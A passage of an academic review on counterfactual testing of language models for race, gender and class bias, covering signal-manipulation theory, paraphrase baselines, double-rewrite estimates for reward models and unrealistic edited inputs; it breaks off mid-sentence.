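Even if a name swap does not change anyone's race, it can change the decision-maker's perception of race, as James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011. Their proposal fits the résumé experiments well, because the employer knows the applicant only through the résumé.

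Weinberger agrees that the employer's belief matters more than the applicant's actual race. But the proposal makes the claim of discrimination depend on identifying who made the decision and when that person first perceived the applicant's race. One can see that the company called back fewer applicants with Black names without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee. He also points out that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal diagram, because past discrimination may have denied an applicant a good education, and the present employer's perception of her did not cause that.

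Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a composite of many elements. An experiment cannot change the whole bundle, but it can change a single element, such as the name on a résumé.

Weinberger replies that this does not explain why experimenters choose the names they do. If a name were part of race, replacing Emily with any other name would change that part. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead chose names for what employers would infer from them. For instance, they dropped Maurice and Jerome because people in a survey did not recognise them as Black names, although birth records showed that Black families used them disproportionately. The names served as proxies for race, and so were distinct from race itself.

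His own account is that the experiment manipulates a signal. The experimenter sets the signal to the value it would have had if the category had been different. Let $C$ be the category, with values $c$ and $c'$, and let $S_c$ now stand for the signal that the applicant would have as a member of category $c$. With the rest of the application fixed, the effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(S_{c'}) - Y(S_c)\,]$$

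In the résumé experiment, $S_c$ might be Emily and $S_{c'}$ Lakisha. An ordinary intervention on a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, so a name assigned at random would carry no information about race. Weinberger's experimenter instead chooses the two names to imitate the usual connection between name and race. The applicant's race does not change, but the result is informative because employers can usually infer race from such names outside the experiment.

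Weinberger compares this with the price of a painting. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original to see how much authenticity is worth, but could list an original as a forgery and see how far the bids fall. That doesn't mean authenticity is just the listing. Similarly, he argues, race can be a social construction without being identical to the names and features people use to recognise it.

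Researchers can also block a signal. Weinberger describes a study by Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway that compared the drivers police stopped by day with those they stopped at night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity by day would suggest that officers were using race. A tester who removes the name from a résumé does something similar, but must then allow for any effect of the missing name.

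His account implies that different signals should give the same result if each set of signals carries all of race's direct influence. Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that this condition rarely holds for language models, since names, dialect and stated race often changed the models' answers in different ways. A first name fails the condition completely if the model does not associate it with any race, and employers might not have associated Maurice or Jerome with one.

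### Detecting discrimination and explaining it

Weinberger accepts much of what Kohler-Hausmann says about the Royals, but argues that putting a cape on a non-Royal would be a good test of whether people on the sidewalk treat the two groups differently. It would not show why that society privileges Royals, or whether it should. An earlier draft, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (Weinberger, 2021), more bluntly accuses her of confusing what discrimination is with how to detect it.

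This is a fair defence of the experiments, but it makes Kohler-Hausmann's position sound more extreme than it is. She writes that audit studies "certainly can produce evidence of discrimination". She thinks they do so because people share a moral conviction that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the studies isolate the effect of race. Weinberger agrees that choosing the right signals takes social knowledge and moral judgement. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call the result an effect of race.

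Weinberger has a practical reason for doing so. Little stops an employer from rejecting someone out of dislike, so a law against racial discrimination has to distinguish that from rejection because of race. If an applicant would have fared just as badly with a white-sounding name, her claim of racial discrimination is weaker. Kohler-Hausmann can explain why rejection because of race would be the more serious wrong, but an investigator still has to find out which of the two happened, and that is hard to do without this kind of comparison.

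In *What is perceived when race is perceived*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) write that the predominant view in causal inference is that the effect of race is the effect of perceived race, and that researchers commonly equate this effect with discriminatory treatment. They do not call such tests impossible or misguided, but they object to researchers presenting the results as neutral science, because any such test depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment. This is much closer to Weinberger's position than their 2020 argument about modularity was, and a tester can act on it by stating both theories alongside her results.

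### When the decision-maker is wrong about race

Weinberger's claim about mistaken perceptions of race is harder to accept. Suppose an employer rejects a white applicant because she mistakenly thinks he is Black. In the 2021 draft, Weinberger wrote that we would not say this man had suffered discrimination based on race. The 2023 version presents the claim as a "potentially controversial" consequence of a view one could consistently hold. On that view, discrimination requires a perception of race that is accurate and affects the decision.

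He defends the view by pointing to what researchers and lawmakers care about. Where people usually identify one another's race correctly, discrimination falls mainly on members of the targeted group. He considers the mistakes that do happen to be aberrations rather than the problem the law exists to address.

A case in the comments on Jessica's post can test this. An employer receives equally good applications from two men named Jamal and two named Jake. One man of each name is Black and the other is white. She screens out names that sound Black, so she rejects both Jamals and keeps both Jakes. On the view Weinberger describes, only the Black Jamal has suffered racial discrimination. Yet the employer treated both Jamals the same way for the same reason, and might never learn that they differed in race.

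It seems better to say that she discriminated by race against both men. This is consistent with Weinberger's point about the wider pattern, since a practice of rejecting applicants named Jamal will mostly harm Black applicants, and that harm is a large part of why the practice matters. His restriction may suit studying how a group fares in society, but it is a poor rule for judging a particular decision.

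The signal account does not require the restriction either. Its formula compares two signals and has no term for whether either is accurate. Bertrand and Mullainathan's applicants were fictitious, so they had no true race for an employer to get wrong. The same is true of the applicants in most prompts used to test language models. If a model rejects an applicant because it infers that he is Black, race caused the rejection, whether or not the inference is correct, and an explanation that cites only his experience omits that cause.

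### A husband, a wife and a dress

Even a tester who accepts Weinberger's account has to decide what the signal would have been if the category had been different. Weinberger summarises a difficult case that Robin Dembroff, Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Elise Sugarman discussed in 2020. An employer fires a man for being married to a man. If he had been a woman married to a man, he would have kept his job, which suggests that the employer discriminated by sex. If he had been a woman married to a woman, the employer would still have fired him, which suggests that the reason was sexual orientation and not sex.

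The comparisons differ because three facts are linked by definition: the employee's sex, the spouse's sex, and whether the two are the same. Any two of these determine the third, so none can change alone. The first comparison changes the kind of marriage but not the spouse's sex, and the second does the reverse.

A tester meets the same choice when a cover letter mentions that the applicant moved to the city with "his husband". If her editing script changes only the words that refer to the applicant, the letter will say "her husband". If it swaps every gendered word, the letter will say "her wife". Suppose a model accepts applicants at these invented rates:

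| | Husband | Wife |
|---|---|---|
| Male applicant | 40% | 60% |
| Female applicant | 60% | 40% |

With her first script, she would find that being female raises the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, while with her second she would find no difference. As Weinberger says of the original case, which result is "the effect of sex" depends on whether sexual orientation belongs to the social category of sex and on why the law protects people from sex discrimination.

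In Kohler-Hausmann's other example, again as Weinberger reports it, a man and a woman go to job interviews wearing the same dress. The test is faulty because only the woman is dressed as people expect. An employer who prefers her may simply dislike men in dresses, and have no preference for women. A fairer comparison would put the man in a suit. To know that, the experimenter has to know how people expect men and women to dress.

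The same line in a résumé can describe a more conventional choice for a woman than for a man. Suppose an applicant took four years off to raise children. If the tester changes the name from Emily to Greg and keeps that line, both versions describe the same break, but the break is less conventional for a father than for a mother. If she removes the break to make Greg's career as conventional for a man as Emily's is for a woman, she gives him four more years of experience. Keeping the line is the better test of whether the model treats men and women with the same career differently, but a worse test of how it treats a typical man and a typical woman.

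The number of such adjustments can grow without limit. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male "Clinton" than they had to Clinton herself, and wondered why he smiled so much. The producers could have made him smile less, but then they would have had to reconsider every other gesture that people judge differently in men and women. Weinberger thinks that at this point asking how people would have treated Clinton as a man becomes indistinguishable from asking how society treats male and female politicians, and that the supposed effect of her gender has no clear causal meaning.

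He places experiments on a spectrum, with this play near one end and a name on a résumé near the other. Prompts vary in the same way. In a table of test scores with a name at the top, the name is the one obvious signal to change. Changing the writer's gender in a personal statement about growing up as a girl in a family of engineers might mean rewriting nearly every sentence, which would produce a different statement.

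### When the model sees only text

The résumé experiments worked because employers had no other evidence of the applicant's race. Weinberger points out that they would have failed if employers could still have inferred it from the applicant's neighbourhood or college. A face or an accent at an interview could also reveal it. Anything a text-only model infers about an applicant's race comes from the prompt, where the tester can edit every word.

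She still has to decide which words to edit, including whether to change the college. As Karvonen and Marks acknowledged, an affiliation such as Howard University can convey more than race. If she changes it, she may alter the applicant's apparent education, but if she leaves it, the model may still infer that he is Black. Weinberger argues that employers may legitimately consider some of the things that race affects, such as qualifications, so an experimenter can hold those fixed. He acknowledges that this is a moral assumption about the specific context.

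The class that a name suggests raises the same problem, and here it affects the size of the reported effect. In the earlier invented example, replacing a higher-status white name with a lower-status Black one reduced acceptance by eight points, two because of race and six because of status. A tester who treats class as a nuisance variable would report a racial effect of two points and count the other six as an off-target change. Someone who thinks assumptions about poverty are part of what being Black means in America could say that all eight points are racial, because the model penalised the applicant for something that is part of being Black there.

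The tester could object that the penalty cannot be racial, because lower-status white names lost the same six points. The other side can accept that figure and argue that a penalty for seeming poor becomes part of racial treatment when a distinctively Black name makes an applicant seem poor. Both sides agree on all four acceptance rates, so running the model again cannot settle the dispute. Weinberger admits that manipulating signals cannot separate race from class, because the choice of signals already assumes an answer. He suggests that sociologists and historians may have more to contribute to that question than experimenters.

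The disagreement can also affect whether a model's explanation counts as mentioning race. Suppose the model rejects the applicant and writes that he seems to come from a "less professional background". If class is separate from race, the explanation mentions the six-point effect of status but omits the two-point effect of race. If class is part of the racial meaning of his name, the explanation mentions part of the effect of race without calling it racial. A tester who searches the explanations for words such as "Black" or "race" would record no mention of race in either case.

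## Separating the factor's effect from the effect of rewording

Almost every counterfactual edit changes some wording that has nothing to do with the target factor. An edit to an applicant's race might also correct a typo, and even people who disagree about whether class is part of race would agree that the typo isn't. To separate out the effect of rewording, a tester can make another edit that changes only the wording, and check whether the counterfactual edit affects the model's output more. Alternatively, she can have a language model add the target factor to a text and then remove it again, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

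### A gender swap and a paraphrase

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 919 diagnosis questions from a medical exam, leaving out questions in which the patient's gender mattered clinically. When they swapped every word that indicated gender, the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. It changed its answer almost as often, on 14.1% of the questions, when they instead had GPT-5.2 reword one randomly chosen sentence in each original question. The 14.9% figure alone is therefore weak evidence of gender bias, since the effect of rewording could account for most of it.

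The rewording is a baseline edit. It is meant to preserve meaning, so it shows how much the output changes under any edit. Yang and colleagues argue that a tester always needs one, because a factor has to be put to the model in some particular wording, and that wording may have effects of its own (a failure of treatment variation irrelevance). If a paraphrase changes the answers as much as a gender swap does, the tester has little reason to attribute the swap's effect to gender.

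The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed its answer less often, on 7.4% of the questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference between the two rates was statistically significant, so gender apparently did affect this model's answers, but much less than the 7.4% alone would suggest.

### Making the comparison fair

A model changes its answers more often when more of the text is reworded. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B descriptions of 100 patients and asked whether each could manage the problem at home. Paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the effect of gender look too small, while comparing a full rewrite with a light paraphrase would make the factor's effect look too large.

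To prevent this, they measure the share of tokens that the real edit changes in each text and ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, they use the closest paraphrase that changes less. They found a match for 196 of 200 gender edits, most of which altered only a few words, but for only 43 of the 196 edits that changed more than a fifth of the text. In one failed match, the edit added expressive language to a 58-token message about arm pain after sneezing. The edit made 222 token changes, and the closest paraphrase made 142.

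They then compare the two edits case by case. Let $p_i$ be the original prompt, $p_i'$ the version with the real edit and $p_i''$ the paraphrase, and let $d$ be the distance between the model's outputs on two prompts. For each case they calculate

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

and test whether the average is above zero. Some questions are easier to disturb than others, but each question supplies both distances, so this does not bias the comparison.

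The simplest choice of $d$ is 1 if the answer flips and 0 if it doesn't. That discards a lot of information. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the model's preferred answer is still "yes" and the flip rate records nothing. Yang and colleagues prefer measures that compare the probabilities directly, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for each answer before and after the edit, and $M$ is their average, then

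$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For the move from 95% to 85%, it is about 0.02.

In simulations, this measure detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. The advantage was greatest when a model nearly always gave the same answer. Asked whether patients needed resources such as tests or a referral, Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" for 99 of the 100, so hardly any edit could flip its answers. (The measure requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies such as Anthropic do not provide.)

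Yang and colleagues also checked that the comparison could detect a known effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than the paraphrases did. Making the patient a year older affected answers to the same question little or no more than a paraphrase did.

### Earlier findings against a baseline

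*MedPerturb*, a 2025 benchmark, found that changes in a patient's gender or style of writing influenced language models' decisions more than those of human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama models and three questions about each patient's care. They swapped the gender markers, removed them, added uncertain phrases such as "maybe", or added expressive language. They used five measures of change, which gave 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline. After correction, none of the 60 tests involving gender was significant. Only five tests were significant, all for expressive language on the smaller model.

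The five positive results are less secure than the negative ones on gender. Expressive rewrites typically changed more than half of the tokens. When GPT-5.2 could not write a paraphrase that matched this amount of change, the paraphrase always changed less, which makes the effect of the expressive rewrite look larger than it is. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because half of these paraphrases made at least 97% of the intended changes.

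The results look different against an easier baseline, the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. The effect of expressive language clearly exceeded this baseline on both models. The effect of gender did not exceed it. The baseline is easier because adding one sentence changes the text much less than rewriting half of it.

An edit's effect can also be compared with how much the answers vary by chance across repeated runs of an unchanged prompt. The effect exceeded this variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not account for the whole difference. The result still suggests that repeated runs, though necessary, cannot rule out that a model is reacting to any change of wording.

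Yang and colleagues also re-analysed *DiscrimEval*, a benchmark whose prompts each describe a decision about a person and state that person's age, race and gender. They compared 14 profiles with that of a white 60-year-old man, across 70 scenarios, and measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model answers "yes". A rise of 1 would take the probability of a "yes" from 50% to 73%. Making the person Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds by 1.00 on average. More surprisingly than in the previous re-analysis, none of the 14 contrasts significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline on either model.

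Yang and colleagues also repeated the original study of the Q-Pain cases, which had found racial disparities in an early model, GPT-2 Large. Five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant. In four of these, a paraphrase also significantly changed the model's probability of denying treatment, so they suspect that much of the apparent racial bias was general sensitivity to wording. That inference is weaker than their paired test, because two effects can both be significant even if one is much larger or they are in opposite directions. In three of the five comparisons, the model denied treatment more often to Asian men, the group the original study had also singled out. A separate test of direction found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian men relative to white men when paraphrases were the baseline.

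### Equal numbers of flips can hide a direction

A paraphrase often changes answers in both directions, while bias changes most of them in the same direction. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 applications from men. A paraphrase flips 15 decisions, eight from rejection to acceptance and seven from acceptance to rejection. Changing the applicants to women also flips 15, all from acceptance to rejection. The flip rates are identical, so comparing them would not reveal the gender effect. But the gender edit lowers the acceptance rate by 15 percentage points, while the paraphrase raises it by one. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, all 15 would go the same way in about one in 16,000 tests.

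The Jensen–Shannon divergence also ignores the direction of a change, since it measures only how far the probabilities moved. Arcuschin and colleagues' definition of a hidden bias would catch this case, because it requires more flips in one direction than in the other. However, rewording can also produce a consistent direction, for instance if the model that writes the edits improves the prose every time. The tester therefore needs to compare the direction of the change with a baseline too.

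Yang and colleagues do this with a regression. They set $s_i = +1$ if an edit changes a text from male to female and $-1$ if it changes it from female to male, and write $y$ for the model's log-odds of a particular answer. They then fit

$$y_i^{\text{edited}} - y_i^{\text{paraphrased}} = \beta s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the gender edit does not explain. The estimate of $\beta$ is the average of the left-hand side after reversing its sign for the female-to-male edits. If there are equally many edits in each direction, any shift that they share cancels out.

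They applied this to 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from the *Bias in Bios* dataset and had two Qwen models choose each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.49 in the larger. In the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

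Both figures are right. For a borderline biography, a fall of half a unit in log-odds lowers the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the models were usually very sure of their answers, and for a biography with log-odds of 10, the same fall lowers the probability only from 99.995% to 99.993%. The association between men and professors was consistent and easy to detect, but it changed almost no decisions on this task. It could matter more in a task with more borderline cases.

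The medical exam questions have no obvious direction because each has four possible diagnoses, but a tester could choose one in advance, such as whether the model diagnoses anxiety more often when the patient is a woman. The decisions in DiscrimEval have a direction, but Yang and colleagues did not test it. They explain that the regression applies less directly when every profile is compared with a single reference. However, they could have subtracted the average shift after a paraphrase from the average shift after a change of profile. Without that comparison, the result of zero out of 14 doesn't show whether the larger model consistently favoured Black people in these scenarios.

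### What a paraphrase cannot rule out

An effect may exist even if it does not significantly exceed the baseline. For the smaller model on the exam questions, the gender swap flipped 0.8 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase, with a p-value of 0.272. That p-value implies that the data are also compatible with an excess of about three points. The MedPerturb experiment had only 100 patients, and DiscrimEval had 70 scenarios. Yang and colleagues say that such results show only that an effect is indistinguishable from the baseline.

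To claim that an effect is negligible, a tester needs an equivalence test, which shows that the effect is smaller than a margin she set in advance. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade answers, added markers to answers without changing the answers themselves. It used equivalence tests on human ratings to test whether people rated the quality as equivalent before it treated the models' lower scores as bias.

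This kind of check would also be useful for paraphrases, because they can change the meaning. In the message about arm pain, the gender swap changed one token, so GPT-5.2 changed one too, replacing "a somewhat intense ache" with "a fairly intense ache". A doctor might read the second description as slightly more serious. If the model being tested does too, the baseline includes a real effect of severity and could hide a real effect of gender. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test conservative.

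A tester can choose a narrower baseline. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which also studies models as judges, changes only spelling and punctuation and keeps the same content words in the same order. Such changes are less likely to alter the emphasis of a sentence. But they also measure something different, because a model can be sensitive to typos but not to rewording, or the reverse.

A paraphrase also gives no new information about an applicant's class, so it cannot separate the effect of class from the effect of race. In the earlier invented example, a name swap cut acceptance by eight points, only two of them because of race. If paraphrasing the same résumé has no effect on average, subtracting that baseline still leaves eight points, and a tester who attributes them all to race overstates its effect by six points.

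To remove those six points, she would need to change her baseline to a name swap that alters the suggested status but not the suggested race, and she may not find suitable names. Two names that suggest the same race and status are easier to find. Swapping them would show how much the model reacts to a change of name itself, which a paraphrase elsewhere in the résumé does not show.

### Saying what writers usually leave out

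An edit can also be unusual in a way that no paraphrase reproduces. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) tested models on sentences with a slot for a person's race. The versions of one sentence defined "a white cartoonist", "an Asian cartoonist" and so on. The models had to label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

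On one set of these templates, most of the models mislabelled positive or neutral sentences as negative significantly more often for white people than for the average of the six groups. The results for white people often resembled those for African Americans. The pattern was similar whether the researchers had trained the models on the task or asked them for a label without training.

Kohankhaki and colleagues don't think this reflects a real bias against white people. English-language writers often mention that a president is Black but rarely that one is white, because they treat white as the default, or what linguists call "unmarked". A sentence about "a white president" is therefore unusual, which may be why the models make mistakes.

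This is plausible, but no experiment in the paper varied how unusual the wording was while keeping the race the same. It may also be that texts that call someone white are often about racial conflict, and the models learned a negative association with the word. Under either explanation, the result is little evidence of how the models would treat a white person whose race nobody mentions. The models were also small and lacked the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The largest gap between groups in these mistakes averaged 20.7 percentage points in Llama 2 13B but 2.0 in the newer Llama 3 8B.

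A paraphrase of the definition of a cartoonist would not add an unexpected adjective, so a paraphrase baseline would not remove the effect of that adjective from the result. Kohankhaki and colleagues would prefer not to insert race, and instead to use texts whose writers or subjects are of a race known from other records. That solves the wording problem, but the comparison is no longer controlled because the texts will also differ in other ways.

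### Rewriting twice

Baseline edits show how strongly a model reacts to rewording. Reber and colleagues instead try to remove that reaction from the estimate. They have GPT-4o rewrite responses to add or remove an attribute, such as a positive tone, and compare the scores a reward model gives them.

Suppose a response without the attribute scores 10, and the attribute itself adds 2 points. GPT-4o rewrites the response to add the attribute but also tidies the text, which adds another 3. The rewrite scores 10 + 2 + 3 = 15, so the attribute seems to add 5 points. GPT-4o then rewrites this new version to remove the attribute. The text loses 2 points but stays tidy, so it scores 13. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, gives 15 − 13 = 2, which is the attribute's actual effect.

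In symbols, let $R(y)$ be the score of response $y$, and let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be the result of rewriting $y$ so that the attribute has the value $w$, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. For a response that starts without the attribute, the estimate is

$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$$

For a response that starts with it, GPT-4o first removes the attribute and then restores it:

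$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

RATE is the average of these differences over all the responses.

In one published example, GPT-4o was supposed only to make a response more positive, but it also replaced an apology for not understanding the phrase "task rabbit" with an explanation of the service of that name. The score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. When GPT-4o made the response negative again, it kept the explanation, and the score fell only to 0.094. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would attribute 0.031 to positivity, while comparing the two rewrites attributes 0.014 to it. Most of the apparent effect presumably came from answering the question.

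*Style over Substance* (2026) applies a similar principle to models that review scientific papers. It compares pairs of rewrites that differ in, for example, English proficiency, so that both versions have passed through the rewriting model. It also checks how closely each rewrite resembles the original paper, and compares score differences with how much a reviewing model's scores vary when it reads the same paper ten times.

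A paraphrase can serve the same purpose in a signed comparison. If GPT-4o had paraphrased the response that scored 10, tidying it without adding the attribute, the paraphrase would have scored 13. Subtracting 13 from 15 also gives 2.

### What has to be true for the errors to cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. Let $W$ be the target attribute, $Z$ the features that the rewriter never changes, and $\xi$ the off-target features that it might change, such as grammar. They assume that the rewriter's off-target changes do not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute. They also assume that the score is a sum,

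$$R = R_1(W, Z) + R_2(\xi)$$

so that the value of the attribute does not depend on the grammar. If $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the off-target features of the versions with and without the attribute, the expected value of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = R_1(1,Z) - R_1(0,Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_2(\xi')] - \mathbb{E}[R_2(\xi'')]$$

The last two terms cancel, because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution.

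The calculation can fail if the attribute adds more to the score in a tidy text. Suppose it adds 2 points in the untidy original but 4 after tidying. The rewrites with and without the attribute then score 17 and 13, so the estimate is 4. That is correct for a tidy version of the response, but twice the attribute's effect in the original.

The rewriter's errors can also accumulate. The proof treats the changes made on the second pass as a fresh draw from the same distribution as those on the first. If GPT-4o tidied the text a little more on its second pass and raised its score by another point, to 14, the estimate would be 1.

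Reber and colleagues stress that their assumptions are sufficient for the method to work, and that the theorem shows only that it can work in some situations. Their experiments offer more direct evidence. In one, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and used a reward model that gives lower scores to text with typos. Beginning with a vowel should make no difference to the score. One review with many typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Restoring the vowel left the score at −5.6. With a single rewrite, the vowel therefore appears to lower the score by 2 points, while RATE gives the correct answer of zero. Across the dataset, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

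In another experiment, they measured the effect of length on a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. They selected the reviews so that longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the effect estimated by comparing long and short reviews grew too. The estimate from single rewrites was near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate hardly moved. In the third experiment, they varied how often helpful answers were also complex. The true effect of helpfulness was unknown, but it should not have depended on how often the two occurred together, and RATE's estimate was the most stable.

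On real reward models, simple comparisons found much larger effects of length than RATE did. The developers of one model had tried to remove its predecessor's preference for long answers. RATE's estimates suggest that they reduced this preference by less than a simple comparison indicates, partly because it was smaller to begin with.

### Changes that reverse with the factor

None of these experiments is a strong test of the assumption about direction. GPT-4o corrects typos whether it is adding a vowel or removing one. Making a review longer may well make it more formal too, but a classifier that responds only to sentiment would not react to that. In the helpfulness experiment, an error that depends on the direction of the rewrite could have biased every estimate by roughly the same amount, and the results would still have looked stable.

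Such an error changes the estimate. Suppose that adding the attribute also makes the text more formal, which adds 1 point to the score, and that removing the attribute reverses this. The first rewrite scores 10 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 16. Rewriting back removes both the attribute and the formality but leaves the text tidy, so it scores 13. The estimate is now 3 instead of 2, because both versions are tidy but only the first has the added formality.

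Rewriting back can also change a response too much. In another of Reber and colleagues' examples, the original response called bouillabaisse a "great example of a seafood soup", although its label in the data was "negative". GPT-4o changed this to "a wonderful example", and then, when rewriting back, to "a disappointing example". The score barely rose on the first rewrite, from 0.100 to 0.102, and fell to 0.051 on the second. RATE's estimate for this response is therefore the difference between "wonderful" and "disappointing", neither of which was in the original. Reber and colleagues recognise that some texts have no clear sentiment to reverse, and look for such cases by reading the rewrites.

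*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in using rewritten answers to train reward models. The researchers note that making an answer clearer can also change its length, and that language models cannot reliably change one attribute alone. They therefore pair the same two answers with an unrelated question and train the reward model to treat them as tied. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the model learns not to reward the difference in length.

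A tester could adapt this into a check by asking a model to score the two versions in a setting where the target attribute should not matter. If the more formal version also scored a point higher there, she would have reason to suspect that formality accounted for one of her three points. But she could not simply subtract that point, because the model might weight formality differently in the two settings.

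Entangled factors reverse with the target in this way. If GPT-4o raises an applicant's experience from two years to eight, it may also make her sound more senior, and it will probably undo that when it cuts the experience back to two. With a name swap, the second rewrite adds nothing, because a script that replaces Emily with Lakisha and then restores Emily returns the original résumé exactly. Acceptance in the earlier example goes from 60% to 52% and back to 60%, so RATE gives the same eight-point gap as a single swap. Srivastava and colleagues' approach is little help here either, because the tester would need a decision in which the model responds to class but not to race, and she could only recognise one if she had already separated the two.

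## When the edited input is unrealistic

An edit can create a contradiction, such as eight years of relevant work on the résumé of an applicant who graduated last spring. Neither a paraphrase baseline nor a second rewrite helps in this case. Suppose the extra experience alone would raise the chance of an interview by 15 percentage points and the contradiction lowers it by 20. The tester would see a five-point drop and might conclude that the model counts experience against applicants.

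The edited résumé is an off-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the texts the model was trained on or will receive in use. Testers rarely know what is in a language model's training data, so they usually have to judge whether an employer, doctor or other user would plausibly send such a text.

### Impossible, rare and artificial inputs

Some edits produce descriptions of people who could not exist. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied Matton and colleagues' editing method to a description of a breast cancer patient in her sixties who "experienced menopause at or after age 40". The edit changed only her age group, which put her in her thirties but left her menopause at 40 or later.

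Another edit changed an entry-level employee's job to an executive position but left his salary below $3,000 a month. Mayne and colleagues call this combination inconsistent because it never occurs in the data, but "rare" is more accurate, since the head of a struggling start-up might earn that little. Someone like that could still apply, so testing the model on this case shows how it treats such people, though the result may be a poor guide to how it treats typical applicants.

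An input can also be artificial even when every sentence in it is natural. For example, an employer filling a job has no reason to send a model the same résumé four times under four names and ask for a ranking.

Automated edits can produce nonsense. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 medical exam questions. Their script used the patient's age if the question opened with it, and 45 otherwise. This meant that a phrase about a 45-year-old could precede a case about a newborn, and in one instance it preceded a question about a study's statistics. Six models changed their answers in 20.3% of comparisons with the original questions. Purkayastha and colleagues call this a stress test, not a clean causal intervention. Comparing the "Black male" and "white male" versions with each other would hold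 the mismatch constant, but would still show only how models treat race in a garbled question.

### The dispute over deleting features

Researchers argued about unrealistic inputs well before they tested chatbots' explanations. One way to explain a classifier's output is to delete part of the input and check how the output changes. If a program that labels film reviews becomes much less confident when the word "dreadful" is deleted, the word counts as important. But the deletion leaves a gap or a placeholder that may never have appeared in the program's training data.

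*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a method called remove and retrain. The researcher deletes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. Without retraining, accuracy could fall either because the model lost information or because the input had become unfamiliar. But when two parts of the input carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are gone. If a résumé gives the applicant's experience both in a summary and in the job dates, a model retrained without the summary could recover it from the dates, even if the original model had used only the summary.

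*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) shares the worry but finds this argument too weak. For a single trained model, replacing part of the input clearly caused the change. Asking how the model would have reacted if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training.

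One objection to using unrealistic edited inputs is that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains each judgement by replacing the word with a special placeholder called a mask. Every explanation depends on the model's response to the mask, which never appeared in the training data. Arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers training started from, will largely determine that response.

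Hase and colleagues' remedy is to also train the model on copies of its training texts with most of the words removed, so that it learns to handle such inputs. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The remedy is useful to a developer who is still training a model, but a tester who retrained a finished model would no longer be studying the model whose explanation she doubted.

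Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a reason to permit unrealistic inputs in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat a model as a technical system whose inputs cause its output. A real person's age limits their years of experience, but a researcher can still enter an applicant's age as 30 and their experience as 35 years.

Their example is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is half a point above its average. The Shapley value, a popular measure, divides that half point between the inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes.

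If the analyst respects the correlation, learning that $x_2 = 1$ also reveals that $x_1 = 1$. This raises the expected output from ½ to 1 if $x_2$ comes first, and changes nothing if it comes second. The credit given to $x_2$ is

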